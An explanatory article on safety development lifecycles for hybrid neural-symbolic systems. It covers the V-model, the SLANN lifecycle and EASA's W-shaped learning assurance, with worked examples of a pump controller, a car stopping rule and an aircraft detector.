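# Safety-Oriented Development Lifecycles for Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Systems

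## Hybrid neural-symbolic systems and the standard safety lifecycle

In a hybrid neural-symbolic system, a trained neural network and explicit rules, logic or a symbolic program jointly produce the behaviour. Engineers combine the two because they suit different jobs. For example, a network can learn from photographs to recognise a pedestrian, which nobody knows how to specify completely in rules, while an explicit rule can require a car to stop for a pedestrian, so that the network does not have to learn this by trial and error. A system is safety-critical if its failure could injure people or damage property or the environment. Developers of such systems follow a development lifecycle, an ordered series of steps that leads from requirements to a tested product and produces evidence along the way. The standard lifecycle was developed for programs that people write line by line, whereas a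 trained network learns its behaviour from data.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. Training sets the weights, and people usually don't choose them individually. In supervised learning, the most familiar form of training, developers collect examples with known answers, such as images labeled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the labels. A symbolic rule is a statement in a formal notation whose terms people have defined, such as "IF red light OR pedestrian THEN stop". A person can read the rule, dispute it and change it, and a program can apply it to every case that its terms cover.

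### Three arrangements of network and rules

The field is also called neurosymbolic AI, and it covers a wide range of systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) includes language models that write and run code, as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which checks its proofs with the proof checker Lean. There are several taxonomies of these systems. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares one with six classes to another with three, and notes that applications are often hard to place in the six-class one. For safety work, the most important difference between systems is where the rules are located, because that determines what an analyst can inspect.

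Developers can build rules into the network by translating them into its structure and weights. The stopping rule above needs only one unit with two inputs, one for a red light and one for a pedestrian, each set to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose both inputs have a weight of 4 and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 2. A red light or a pedestrian alone gives 4, both give 8 and neither gives 0, so the unit computes the rule's OR. Training on data can then refine the rule or spoil it. For example, if the pedestrian weight falls to 1.5, the unit stays off when a pedestrian appears without a red light.

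A network can instead provide the input to a symbolic reasoner. DeepProbLog combines neural networks with a probabilistic logic program, and a standard task for it is to add two handwritten digits given as images. The network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the program does the addition. Because the arithmetic is built into the program, the network only has to learn to recognize the digits, which it does from pairs of images labeled only with their sum.

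In the remaining arrangement, symbolic checks surround a network that makes the decisions. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a *shield* for a learned controller. Developers derive the shield from a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. The controller proposes an action, and the shield lets it pass or replaces it with a safe one, changing as little as possible. Developers can also put the shield in front of the controller, so that the controller can choose only safe actions. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such enforcement from penalties during training, which encourage compliance but allow trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs. A shield still depends on the perception component, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian that the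 component misses.

### The V-model

Safety engineers aim for tolerable risk rather than zero risk. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. The classical methods have a good record by this measure. At the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets, a person could expect to fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

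Much of that engineering follows the V-model, a lifecycle that goes down from requirements to implementation and back up through matching levels of testing. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the descent in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The descent starts from a hazard. For a function that keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, the hazard is following too closely, and engineers derive from it the safety goal of keeping a safe gap. A functional requirement makes the goal more definite (brake when the gap falls below a minimum for the current speed), and technical requirements divide the work among radar, processor and brakes. Software requirements specify the formula for the minimum gap and the time allowed to compute it. Engineers then design the architecture and each software unit, and write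 the code at the bottom of the V.

Each stage on the way up tests the work of a stage on the way down. Unit tests compare each piece of code with its design, integration tests compare the assembled pieces with the architecture, and tests of the complete software compare it with the software requirements. Trials in the vehicle then show whether the safety goal holds. Engineers also check every refinement against the level above it on the way down, because an error in the requirements costs far more to repair once the system exists. ISO 26262 lists 83 methods for the software part alone, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. The standard recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the risk of the function, which it grades from A to D.

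### Safety activities along the V

Alongside the development steps, a series of activities deals only with harm. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) sets out the usual order of these activities, which draws on aviation practice. The examples below continue with the distance-keeping function.

| Activity | Place on the V | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
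| Preliminary hazard identification (PHI) | Start of the descent | List the hazards of the proposed system: the car follows too closely, or brakes hard for no reason |
| Functional hazard analysis (FHA) | Specification and early design | Estimate how severe and how probable the accidents from each hazard are |
| Preliminary system safety analysis (PSSA) | Design | Check the proposed design against the safety requirements, refine them and steer the design, for example towards a second sensor |
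| System safety analysis (SSA) | Implementation and testing | Collect evidence that the completed system meets its safety requirements |
| Safety case | Grows throughout, complete at delivery | Argue from the evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use |

PHI is the most important activity because all the later ones work from its list, and any hazard it misses gets no analysis and no requirement. To make omissions less likely, analysts go through the system with a fixed set of guide words that prompt them to consider variations of its intended behaviour. Standards label these activities differently. The National Academies give eight steps for a functional safety assessment, including maintenance and monitoring after delivery. The safety case has to trace every hazard through the goals and requirements to the code and its test results.

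The terms verification and validation recur at every stage. Verification is checking that a product meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification and the product suit the intended use. A product can pass one check and fail the other. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an example that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described some forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor in which a small amount of catalyst governed the strength of the reaction. One requirement read, "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." A fault arose just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting, so the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated. The system engineers had meant the temperature and pressure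 in the reactor. Verification against the programmers' reading would have found no error. Only validation could have caught the problem, by having someone who knew the process ask what the requirement had to achieve.

### Why learning does not fit

The left arm of the V assumes that engineers can specify a component completely before they build it, which is not possible for many tasks that call for a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cite evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories and that people also need examples. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, treat incomplete requirements as deliberate, because developers choose a network when they do not know the full relation between inputs and outputs. A lifecycle that demands a complete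 specification at the outset therefore defeats the purpose of learning.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) rejects using training data in place of the missing specification, and Salay and Czarnecki explain why. A specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set covers a finite number and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain few of them, and road conditions can drift away from those in the data. Training also doesn't verify the network, because the algorithm fits the network to the examples and so produces agreement with them. Between the examples, according to the National Academies, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, the assumption that an input between two known cases will get a response between theirs. Networks can violate that assumption without this showing in their accuracy. One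 system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

The third difficulty is tracing hazards to code. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines that implement a requirement, and DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires such links in both directions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this link breaks at the weights, which serve as source code but are not specified in any requirements document. Kurd and Kelly had similarly observed in 2003 that an ordinary network spreads its function across its weights, so nobody can say what a single weight is for or which hazard a change to it might cause. They concluded that networks would stay in advisory roles until someone could analyse their internal workings.

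The link between a neural network's requirements and its behaviour is statistical. Developers know how often the network was right on a sample, but no chain of design decisions explains why it should be right on the next input. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Writers on the subject often attribute the problem to chance in this way, but many trained networks always give the same output for the same input, so testers can repeat a test as usual.

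Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still make sense when the specification is missing, and how many still make sense when people cannot interpret the implementation. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends and averaged the scores over the four risk grades.

| Condition | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
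|---|---|---|
| No specification, implementation interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, implementation not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

Both conditions usually apply to a perception network. A method that fails under either one alone will fail under the two together, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still work for such a network. The scores count methods and don't measure how many faults each would have found. They do show that opacity leaves almost all testing methods usable but rules out inspection, walkthroughs and other checks that require an understanding of the implementation.

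Some of the V-model is still usable. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* notes that engineers can still write complete high-level requirements for a learned component, trace them to hazards, specify the data they need, and verify the collected data against that specification. Newer lifecycles extend the V-model with a second V for learning, forming a W. Two examples are the Safety Lifecycle for Artificial Neural Networks (SLANN) by Kurd and Kelly and the W-shaped lifecycle from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

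### What a symbolic form might restore

The case for hybrids in safety work is that they may recover some of the verification lost with neural networks. If part of the system's behaviour has a symbolic form, analysts can examine a rule for hazards it could cause, remove it or add a condition, and record the decision in the safety case. Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed networks that represent knowledge in readable form for this reason. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for vehicles and drones that use today's large models. They propose putting an explicit description of objects, positions and relations between perception and planning, because a requirement such as collision avoidance has to be stated in terms of objects and distances rather than pixels.

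This is a hypothesis, and it can fail at a different point in each arrangement. When rules are built into a network, the analyst can rely on reading them only if they still describe what the network computes after training. When a network feeds a reasoner, the analyst can inspect every step of the reasoning, but, as Marra and colleagues point out, the trace does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Their example is a driving system that represents pedestrians as red lights. It stops for both, as the rule requires, even though the symbol is wrong, much as "controlled variables" was in the reactor. When a shield is used, the guarantee depends on a formal specification and on assumptions about perception and the environment, any of which may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask that the symbolic description include its uncertainty and report "unknown" where the evidence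 is poor, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact.

The symbolic part can also be hard to check, even though people can read it. The aerospace and defence company Thales, in its *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), separates simple rule systems, which conventional verification handles well, from large reasoning engines and layered ontologies, for which it calls for a new process much as it does for learned models. Some of the limits come from logic itself. A truth table can show whether any formula in propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT, is valid, but the table doubles in size with each added variable. For the richer first-order logic, no general procedure can decide every case. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods go part of the way towards checking each half of a hybrid separately, but need changes before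 they can be applied to some designs.

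## A W-shaped lifecycle for networks that hold rules

When developers build rules into a network, later training can change them unnoticed. In 2003, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York designed the Safety Lifecycle for Artificial Neural Networks (SLANN) to address this problem. Developers write down rules, build a network from them, train it and turn the trained network back into rules. They then repeat the sequence under tighter restrictions. After each conversion back to rules, analysts can look for hazards before development continues.

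Kurd, Kelly and Austin explain in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* why existing approaches did not satisfy them. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at its lowest integrity level. Some researchers had tried to make networks more dependable by training several for the same task, each with different data or a different learning algorithm. These ensembles made very few errors, but each network was still a black box whose inputs and outputs people could observe without understanding how one led to the other. Nobody could therefore argue from its workings that a particular hazard would not occur.

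### Three levels and the shape of a W

SLANN has three levels. At the symbolic level, people collect, analyse and edit rules, and no training takes place. At the neural learning level, an algorithm trains the network on examples. At the translation level between them, an insertion algorithm turns rules into units, connections and weights on the way down, and an extraction algorithm derives rules from the trained network on the way up.

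Drawn with time running from left to right, the process looks like a W. Developers start at the top with rules, go down to train the network, come up to examine what it has learned, then go down for a second round of training and come up again. Unlike in the V-model, the top and bottom hold the same knowledge in two notations, so an analyst can compare the rules from before training with those from after it. Aviation Today (2021) reported on a separate W-shaped model for avionics, from EASA and the company Daedalean.

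The safety activities come from the standard lifecycle: preliminary hazard identification (PHI), functional hazard analysis (FHA, which appears twice) and preliminary system safety analysis (PSSA).

| Stage | Level | Input | Output | Safety activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination of requirements | Symbolic | The problem to solve | Informal, deliberately incomplete requirements | PHI |
| Sub-initial knowledge | Symbolic | Requirements and expert knowledge | Logical rules | PHI continues, then first FHA |
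| Initial knowledge | Symbolic | Rules corrected after FHA | Rules in a form ready for insertion | None of its own |
| Dynamic learning | Neural | Network built from the rules, training data | Network with new weights and perhaps new units | PSSA between rounds of training |
| Refined symbolic knowledge | Symbolic | Trained network | Extracted rules, which experts may edit | Second FHA |
| Static learning | Neural | Network with the edited rules inserted, new data | Network adapted within fixed bounds | Bounds from the second FHA apply |
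| Knowledge extraction | Symbolic | Adapted network | Its current rules | Review and maintenance |

### One rule through the stages

Suppose that a network will decide when to stop an industrial pump, using a thermometer, a vibration sensor and a switch that puts the pump in test mode. One of its rules is to shut down if overheated and not in test mode. (The pump and the numbers below are hypothetical.)

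The engineers first state informally that the pump should stop before heat damages it, but that technicians must be able to run it hot during tests. Nobody can list every combination of load, vibration and temperature that leads to damage, so the requirements stay incomplete. For PHI, the analysts treat the pump as a black box and consider what harm it could do. A hot pump could keep running and catch fire, or a healthy pump could stop while other machinery depends on its coolant.

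Experts then write what they know as rules, including the shutdown rule. This sub-initial knowledge may have gaps and mistakes. In the first FHA, analysts examine how each rule could lead to a hazard. The shutdown rule, for example, doesn't apply in test mode, so if a technician forgets to switch test mode off, an overheated pump keeps running. To prevent this, the analysts can add a second rule that shuts the pump down at a critical temperature in any mode. They also identify the rules that matter most for safety, so that developers can collect training data for them, such as recordings of pumps overheating in normal operation.

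Next, the experts put the corrected rules into a form that an insertion algorithm can build into a network. "Overheated", for example, has to correspond to an input, such as a temperature above 90 °C. The rules in this form are the initial knowledge, and the algorithm creates the first network from them.

During dynamic learning, the training algorithm adjusts the weights and can add hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs and can represent rules that no expert wrote. The network might learn from records of past breakdowns to stop a pump that vibrates strongly under a heavy load. But training can also damage a good rule. If almost every overheated pump in the data was also vibrating, the network can fit the data about as well with a narrower rule that shuts a pump down only if it is overheated, vibrating and not in test mode. A pump that overheated without vibrating would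 then keep running until it reached the critical temperature.

PSSA lets analysts catch this change during training. They carry it out between epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. Each time, they extract the current rules and examine them for hazards. In this case, they would find the added condition about vibration.

### Editing the rules or changing the data

Kurd, Kelly and Austin give analysts two ways to respond to a hazard they find during training. They can edit the rules by hand, here by deleting the vibration condition and inserting the corrected rule into the network. Or they can order further training on new data chosen to help correct the network, such as recordings of pumps that overheated without vibrating. Developers repeat the cycle until analysis shows that performance is good enough.

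Editing a rule works best when the analysts know exactly what it should be. The edit takes effect immediately and leaves a clear record for the safety case. But it does not change the data, so if training continues on the same examples, the network may relearn the vibration condition. New data remove the cause of the error, and they also help when analysts can recognise bad behaviour but cannot write the correct rule. For example, they may know that a smoothly running pump can overheat, but not at what temperature it is in danger. However, someone has to obtain the recordings, perhaps by overheating pumps on purpose. In many cases it therefore makes sense to correct the rule and also add examples that keep it correct.

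### Deciding which later changes to allow

After dynamic learning, the developers extract the refined symbolic knowledge, and experts can edit it again. The second FHA has a different purpose from the first. The analysts now consider how the rules might change in later training, and decide in advance which of those changes are acceptable. For networks based on if-then logic, Kurd, Kelly and Austin propose going through the effects of adding, removing or inverting a rule's conditions. Applied to the shutdown rule, and leaving aside the extra rule for critical temperatures, the analysis could look like this:

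| Change | Effect on the pump | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add "and vibrating" | Keeps running if it overheats without vibrating | Forbid |
| Remove "not in test mode" | Stops when overheated, even during tests | Allow, because only the tests suffer |
| Remove "overheated" | Stops whenever it leaves test mode | Forbid, because other machinery needs the coolant |
| Invert "overheated" | Stops when cool and runs when hot | Forbid |
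| Invert "not in test mode" | Stops for overheating only during tests | Forbid |

Developers then translate the decisions into limits on the network's parameters. For example, the car's stopping rule in the previous section failed when training reduced the pedestrian weight below the unit's threshold of 2. If developers fix the threshold and keep that weight above 2, training can still adjust the weight, but a pedestrian alone will always switch the unit on.

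Other hybrid networks use fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "hot" can be true to a degree. Analysts set limits on how much the numbers in these rules may change. For example, they might let the pump's overheating threshold vary between 85 and 92 °C. They can also look for sudden jumps in the output, which could be hazardous in a controller even if every value is within its limits.

The network then goes through static learning, in which training can adjust the parameters within these limits but cannot change the structure. Fixing the structure rules out some faults. Kurd, Kelly and Austin point out that a network that adds units as it learns can run out of memory, and that internal changes can make it respond too slowly.

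Because of these restrictions, static learning can continue after the system goes into service. Dynamic learning in SLANN takes place during development. These names are easy to misread because other authors use "static" for networks that do not learn in operation. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), written as guidance for NASA, uses that definition and calls a network dynamic if it learns during operation.

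Static learning is a compromise between safety and performance. Kurd and Kelly had considered the simpler option of allowing learning during development and forbidding it afterwards. A safety argument about the finished network would then stay valid because the network would not change. But they worried that this could restrict the network too much, since adapting to new conditions is one of the main reasons to use a neural network.

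Developers can extract the rules again at any time during static learning. If the temperature limit in the pump's shutdown rule has moved from 90 to 86 °C, for example, the pump may be wearing out or its cooling may be getting worse. Engineers can therefore use the extracted rules to detect changes in the machine or its surroundings and to keep the original knowledge base up to date.

### Certifying a partial function

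Even after all these steps, developers usually cannot show that the network does everything its users want, because the full function was unknown from the start. Kurd, Kelly and Austin therefore propose certifying networks on a "partial-but-safe" basis. A network may cover only part of the desired function if analysts have identified and mitigated all the hazards of that part. They make an exception for networks that approximate a nonlinear function, as many controllers do, because they think developers may be able to assure that the function is complete.

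Whether a partial set of rules can be safe depends on what happens when the network does nothing. If the pump network lacks an energy-saving rule, the pump wastes some electricity, but without a rule about failing bearings, the pump may break while the network gives no command to stop. For a protective function, a missing rule is itself a hazard, so developers would need another safeguard for the cases the network does not cover.

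The proposal also replaces the need for a complete specification with the need for a complete list of hazards. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this in a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, whose safety argument for adaptive controllers starts from a list of hazards that is "known and intentionally complete". Such a list is probably easier to produce than a complete specification, though no test can show that it is complete. A pump can hurt people in a limited number of ways, whereas its sensors can produce endless combinations of readings.

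### Rodvold's earlier lifecycle

In 1999, before SLANN, Rodvold published a lifecycle for neural networks in critical applications. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) compares it to the waterfall model of conventional software development, in which developers finish each phase before starting the next.

Rodvold's process depends on a complete specification at the beginning, which Kurd, Kelly and Austin at York consider highly idealistic. They also think it concentrates too much on properties such as memory use and running time, and too little on controlling what the network learns and does. They object to its heavy reliance on documenting each phase of development, because a record that developers followed a process is weak evidence that the resulting network is safe. Kurd and Kelly had already criticised lifecycles of this kind in 2003 for treating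 the network as a black box and making no provision for hazard analysis.

The objections about specification and hazard analysis are the most serious, because a team could follow every step of a well-documented process without asking how the network might cause an accident. The complaint about memory and running time is more a matter of emphasis, since the York authors include both in their list of possible faults. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of black-box methods. Developers can use them, but not SLANN, on a network whose weights nobody knows how to translate into rules.

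### What SLANN depends on

Every hazard analysis in SLANN after PHI depends on rules that people can relate to the real world. This is realistic for the pump, because its inputs are temperature, vibration and the position of a switch. Kurd and Kelly originally developed the lifecycle for decision problems, which often have meaningful inputs. But no expert can write a useful rule about the brightness of a single pixel in a camera image. Kurd, Kelly and Austin suggest that developers of image-processing networks could use image filters as building blocks in place of rules without changing the lifecycle. That seems optimistic, because filters are harder to analyse for hazards. Analysts can work out what happens if the pump's rule loses the condition "not in test mode", but it is hard to say how a small change to a filter that responds to edges at a certain angle would affect the risk of missing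 a pedestrian, even though the filter has an exact mathematical description.

SLANN also depends on faithful translation between rules and network, and one pass through the W involves at least four translations, two in each direction. Kurd, Kelly and Austin expect extraction to be easier from a hybrid network than from an ordinary one, because inserting rules gives the hybrid network an orderly structure. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* describes a trade-off in which developers avoid the black box but have to solve the additional problem of extraction.

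The consequences of a bad translation depend on where it happens. Suppose the extraction after dynamic learning misses the rule about vibration under a heavy load. If developers build the next network from the extracted rules alone, that network will lack the rule, but the analysts will have examined everything that went into it. The error reduces performance, and it affects safety only if the missing rule protected someone. If the developers edit the trained weights instead, the network can retain behaviour that the extraction missed and nobody analysed. The risk is similar during static learning, because the extracted rules then describe a network that is already in use.

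High average agreement between the extracted rules and the network offers limited reassurance. If the pump network orders a shutdown for 500 out of 100,000 sensor readings, rules that never order a shutdown would still agree with it on 99.5% of the readings. Analysts would probably notice if the shutdown rule were missing, but they could easily overlook a small error in one of its conditions.

The analysis also takes much more work for larger networks. The shutdown rule has two conditions, and an analyst can go through its possible changes in a few minutes. A network might instead have 50 rules, each with four conditions drawn from a list of 30. Training could remove or invert any of the four conditions in a rule, or add any of the other 26 in either a positive or a negative form. That makes 60 single changes per rule and 3,000 for the whole network. Training can also make several changes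 at once, and there are about 4.5 million possible pairs of changes. Software could work through many of these, but people would still have to define which results are hazardous.

Kurd and colleagues at York report a version of this problem, in which safety engineers cannot practically determine the bounds for a controller with several inputs. They also note that even carefully chosen fixed bounds assume certain operating conditions and may no longer be valid when something unexpected happens. A limit that protects an aircraft engine in normal flight could be wrong when the pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. Analysts can use the second FHA to approve changes only for situations they have thought of.

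Research on explaining neural networks had not removed these limits by the end of the 2010s. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review that maps research to the lifecycle in IEC 61508, found that methods for explaining networks worked only for certain types of model, certain tasks or small networks. None could provide explanations in real time, and researchers lacked a method for evaluating the explanations. Analysts who carry out PSSA need such a method to decide whether to trust the rules they are reviewing.

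### Later use

SLANN did not at first specify a type of network. Kurd and Kelly supplied one, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), which holds its knowledge as fuzzy rules. Their paper *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007) describes its design, and their earlier *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) takes a SCANN through the lifecycle for a controller in a simulated aircraft engine. This walkthrough is evidence that developers can carry out the stages and safety activities together on a realistic control problem. Testing whether SLANN uncovers more hazards than another process would require applying both to the same system.

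Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that it was still considered impossible to prove systems with neural networks acceptably safe in uses such as autonomous vehicles. One of the main reasons they gave is that it is hard to show how a network reaches its conclusions, which Kurd and Kelly had tried to make possible sixteen years earlier.

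By then, many developers were using deep networks, which have many layers of units and usually start without any inserted rules. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) presents a process model for these networks and treats AI as a third kind of technology alongside hardware and software. This process avoids SLANN's dependence on translation but gives up the readable rules that SLANN's analysts work on.

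Parts of the York approach remain current. In 2025, the National Academies still counted hazard and risk analysis among the basic tools of safety-critical design. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a readable scene description with a similar aim to SLANN's symbolic level, but it is outside the network, so analysts can inspect it without extracting rules from the weights.

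## W-shaped assurance in aviation and road vehicles

SLANN depends on rules that people can read, so it suits few networks that work on camera images. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, designed a W-shaped process that does not need such rules. They developed it in a joint project that ended in March 2020, and a second project, which ended in May 2021, worked out the steps the first had left open. The evidence for safety comes from the data, the training, and tests of the finished model, an approach EASA calls learning assurance. The process at first covered only machine learning, and EASA first published proposals for symbolic AI and hybrids in June 2026.

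### The steps and what they produce

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the W-shaped assurance process and applies it to a network that detects other aircraft in camera images.

| Step | What developers do | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Derive requirements for the learning component from those of the aircraft system | Requirements for the component and its data |
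| Data management | Collect, label and process data | Separate datasets for training, validation and testing |
| Learning process management | Choose performance measures, candidate designs and a method for selecting among them | A training plan and a working hardware and software environment |
| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation data | One trained model |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate that model on the test data | An estimate of performance on new inputs, and a list of failure cases |
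| Model implementation | Convert the model for the hardware on the aircraft | A model that runs there |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted model | Evidence about running time, memory use and accuracy |
| Independent data and learning verification | Review how the team used the data throughout | Evidence that the data meet their requirements and that the team used them correctly |
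| Requirements verification | Test the component and the system | Evidence that both meet their requirements |

The first V ends when the trained model passes its tests, and the second begins with implementation. Conventional aviation practice already covers the requirements steps at the two outer ends of the W.

Suppose the detector has to find a light aircraft three kilometres away in at least 95% of images. (The numbers here and below are hypothetical.) The data team must decide what a fair set of images contains. With five kinds of light, four kinds of weather, six backgrounds and ten types of aircraft, there are 1,200 combinations, and 50 images of each would make 60,000. Some combinations will be hard to find, and the team must either seek out images of them or exclude them from the conditions in which the detector may operate.

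"Validation" means something different in machine learning than in safety engineering. Developers use validation data to choose between candidate models during training. They keep test data out of that choice, because a model selected for its test score will look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates each detect 95% of aircraft on average and are each tested on 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best will typically score above 96% by luck. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test data only under careful control, because otherwise the performance guarantee no longer holds.

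Such a guarantee can take a simple mathematical form. For one fixed model and *n* independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than *ε*:

P(|measured − true| > *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

With 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is below 0.1%. This holds only if the test images are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the images in service. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so 10,000 frames from a single flight give much weaker evidence than 10,000 images from different flights. The inequality also gives no assurance about kinds of weather missing from the test data.

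### Why implementation has its own V

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and run it on different hardware in the aircraft. To make it fit, they may simplify the model or store its weights with fewer digits. This changes the function the network computes, so good results from the first V may not hold for the converted model. Cima and colleagues therefore ask developers to check how the conversion affects the properties they have already established.

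In a hybrid, rounding a weight during conversion can break a rule such as the stopping rule from the first section. SLANN would keep that rule's pedestrian weight above the unit's threshold of 2. If training leaves the weight at 2.04 and the conversion rounds it to 2.0, a pedestrian alone no longer switches the unit on. The network in the car then breaks the stopping rule, even though the trained network and any rules analysts extracted from it obeyed it. SLANN's stages do not include this conversion, so a team using SLANN would need to add the second half of EASA's W or something similar.

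The independent check on data also catches overlap between the training and test data. If the team divided its images at random, frames from the same flight could end up in both sets, and the detector could score well by recognising particular clouds. The test score and the tests on the aircraft's hardware might not reveal this, but a reviewer who traced each image back to its flight would notice it.

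### Test results in place of extracted rules

Analysts can edit a set of rules at the middle peak of SLANN's W. They have less to work on at the middle peak of EASA's W, where they have a performance estimate and examples of failures. If the detector misses aircraft against snow, they can order more images of snow, choose another design or prohibit flights over snow, but they cannot find and delete a faulty condition as they could in a set of rules.

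The two approaches are compatible. A team that has built rules into a network could extract them again during learning verification and examine them alongside the test results. But learning assurance does not require that step, so a network could pass even if its original rules were badly altered, as long as it performed well on the test data.

Hazard analysis enters the EASA process mainly through the failure cases, which developers pass to the safety assessment. Analysts then consider what the rest of the system does when the network is wrong. The traffic detector, for example, works with conventional tracking software that follows an aircraft from one image to the next. If the network misses 5% of aircraft, it could miss the same aircraft three times in a row in close to 5% of cases, because haze that hides an aircraft in one image will probably hide it in the next two. The rate would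 be about 1 in 8,000 if the errors were independent, so analysts have to measure it on sequences of images.

### A declared domain as a substitute for traceability

EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It replaces tracing code back to requirements with a precise description of the conditions that the system can handle. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, distinguishes two such descriptions, an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the AI part. EASA calls them a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can show that an output occurred under conditions for which they have evidence, even though they can no longer show which rule produced it.

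For the traffic detector, the operational design domain might include altitudes from 300 to 3,000 metres, visibility above five kilometres and a sun at least five degrees above the horizon. These limits define what data the team collects, what conditions the testers cover and what the aircraft checks in flight. Altitude is easy to measure, but a smear on the lens or an aircraft of an unfamiliar shape is not, so developers need a separate method to detect images unlike those in the training data. Cima and colleagues consider this check essential because the performance guarantee applies only to inputs from the expected distribution.

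This is a reasonable way to limit what developers have to prove, but it replaces only part of what traceability provided. A link from requirement to code helps an engineer understand why a program behaves as it does and where to repair it, whereas a declared domain only gives the conditions under which the network usually works. An average over the domain can also hide a dangerous weakness. If images with a low sun make up 2% of the test data, a detector could miss every aircraft in them, find 99% of the others and still score 97%. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate requirement for each important condition, if they know which those are.

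Experts usually have to name those conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded data using kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. The same data always give the same domain, and the result can serve as a monitor that warns when the system is approaching its limits. This could reveal combinations of conditions that experts would not have listed. But the domain can contain only recorded quantities, so if the state of the lens was not logged, the monitor will accept a dirty lens.

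### Knowledge bases and hybrids in Proposed Issue 03

EASA has developed its guidance through a series of concept papers. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA reported that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards, but it limited the guidance to machine learning. Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, with a comment period until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and advanced automation (where the human user may be remote or absent).

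EASA's term for symbolic AI is logic- and knowledge-based AI. According to mefby, the term covers systems in which a reasoning engine draws inferences from a knowledge base, but not traditional programs in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it. If a programmer writes "IF overheated AND NOT test mode THEN stop" into the pump's control software, for example, the result is an ordinary program.

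An engine could instead work from three general statements: an overheated pump is failing, a failing machine must stop, and a machine that cools a reactor must keep running. Each is sensible, but together they imply that an overheated pump that cools a reactor must both stop and keep running. Nobody wrote that contradiction, and an analyst who reviewed the statements one at a time could miss it. EASA therefore considers that such systems need their own form of assurance.

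That assurance focuses on the knowledge base much as learning assurance focuses on data. According to mefby, developers have to show that their data, test scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative. For the pump, correctness means that each statement is true of real pumps. Completeness would require a further statement about which duty takes priority in a conflict. The meaning of "representative" is less clear, because a knowledge base is not a sample of anything. The most useful interpretation is probably that the scenarios used to test the engine should represent the conditions in its operational design domain.

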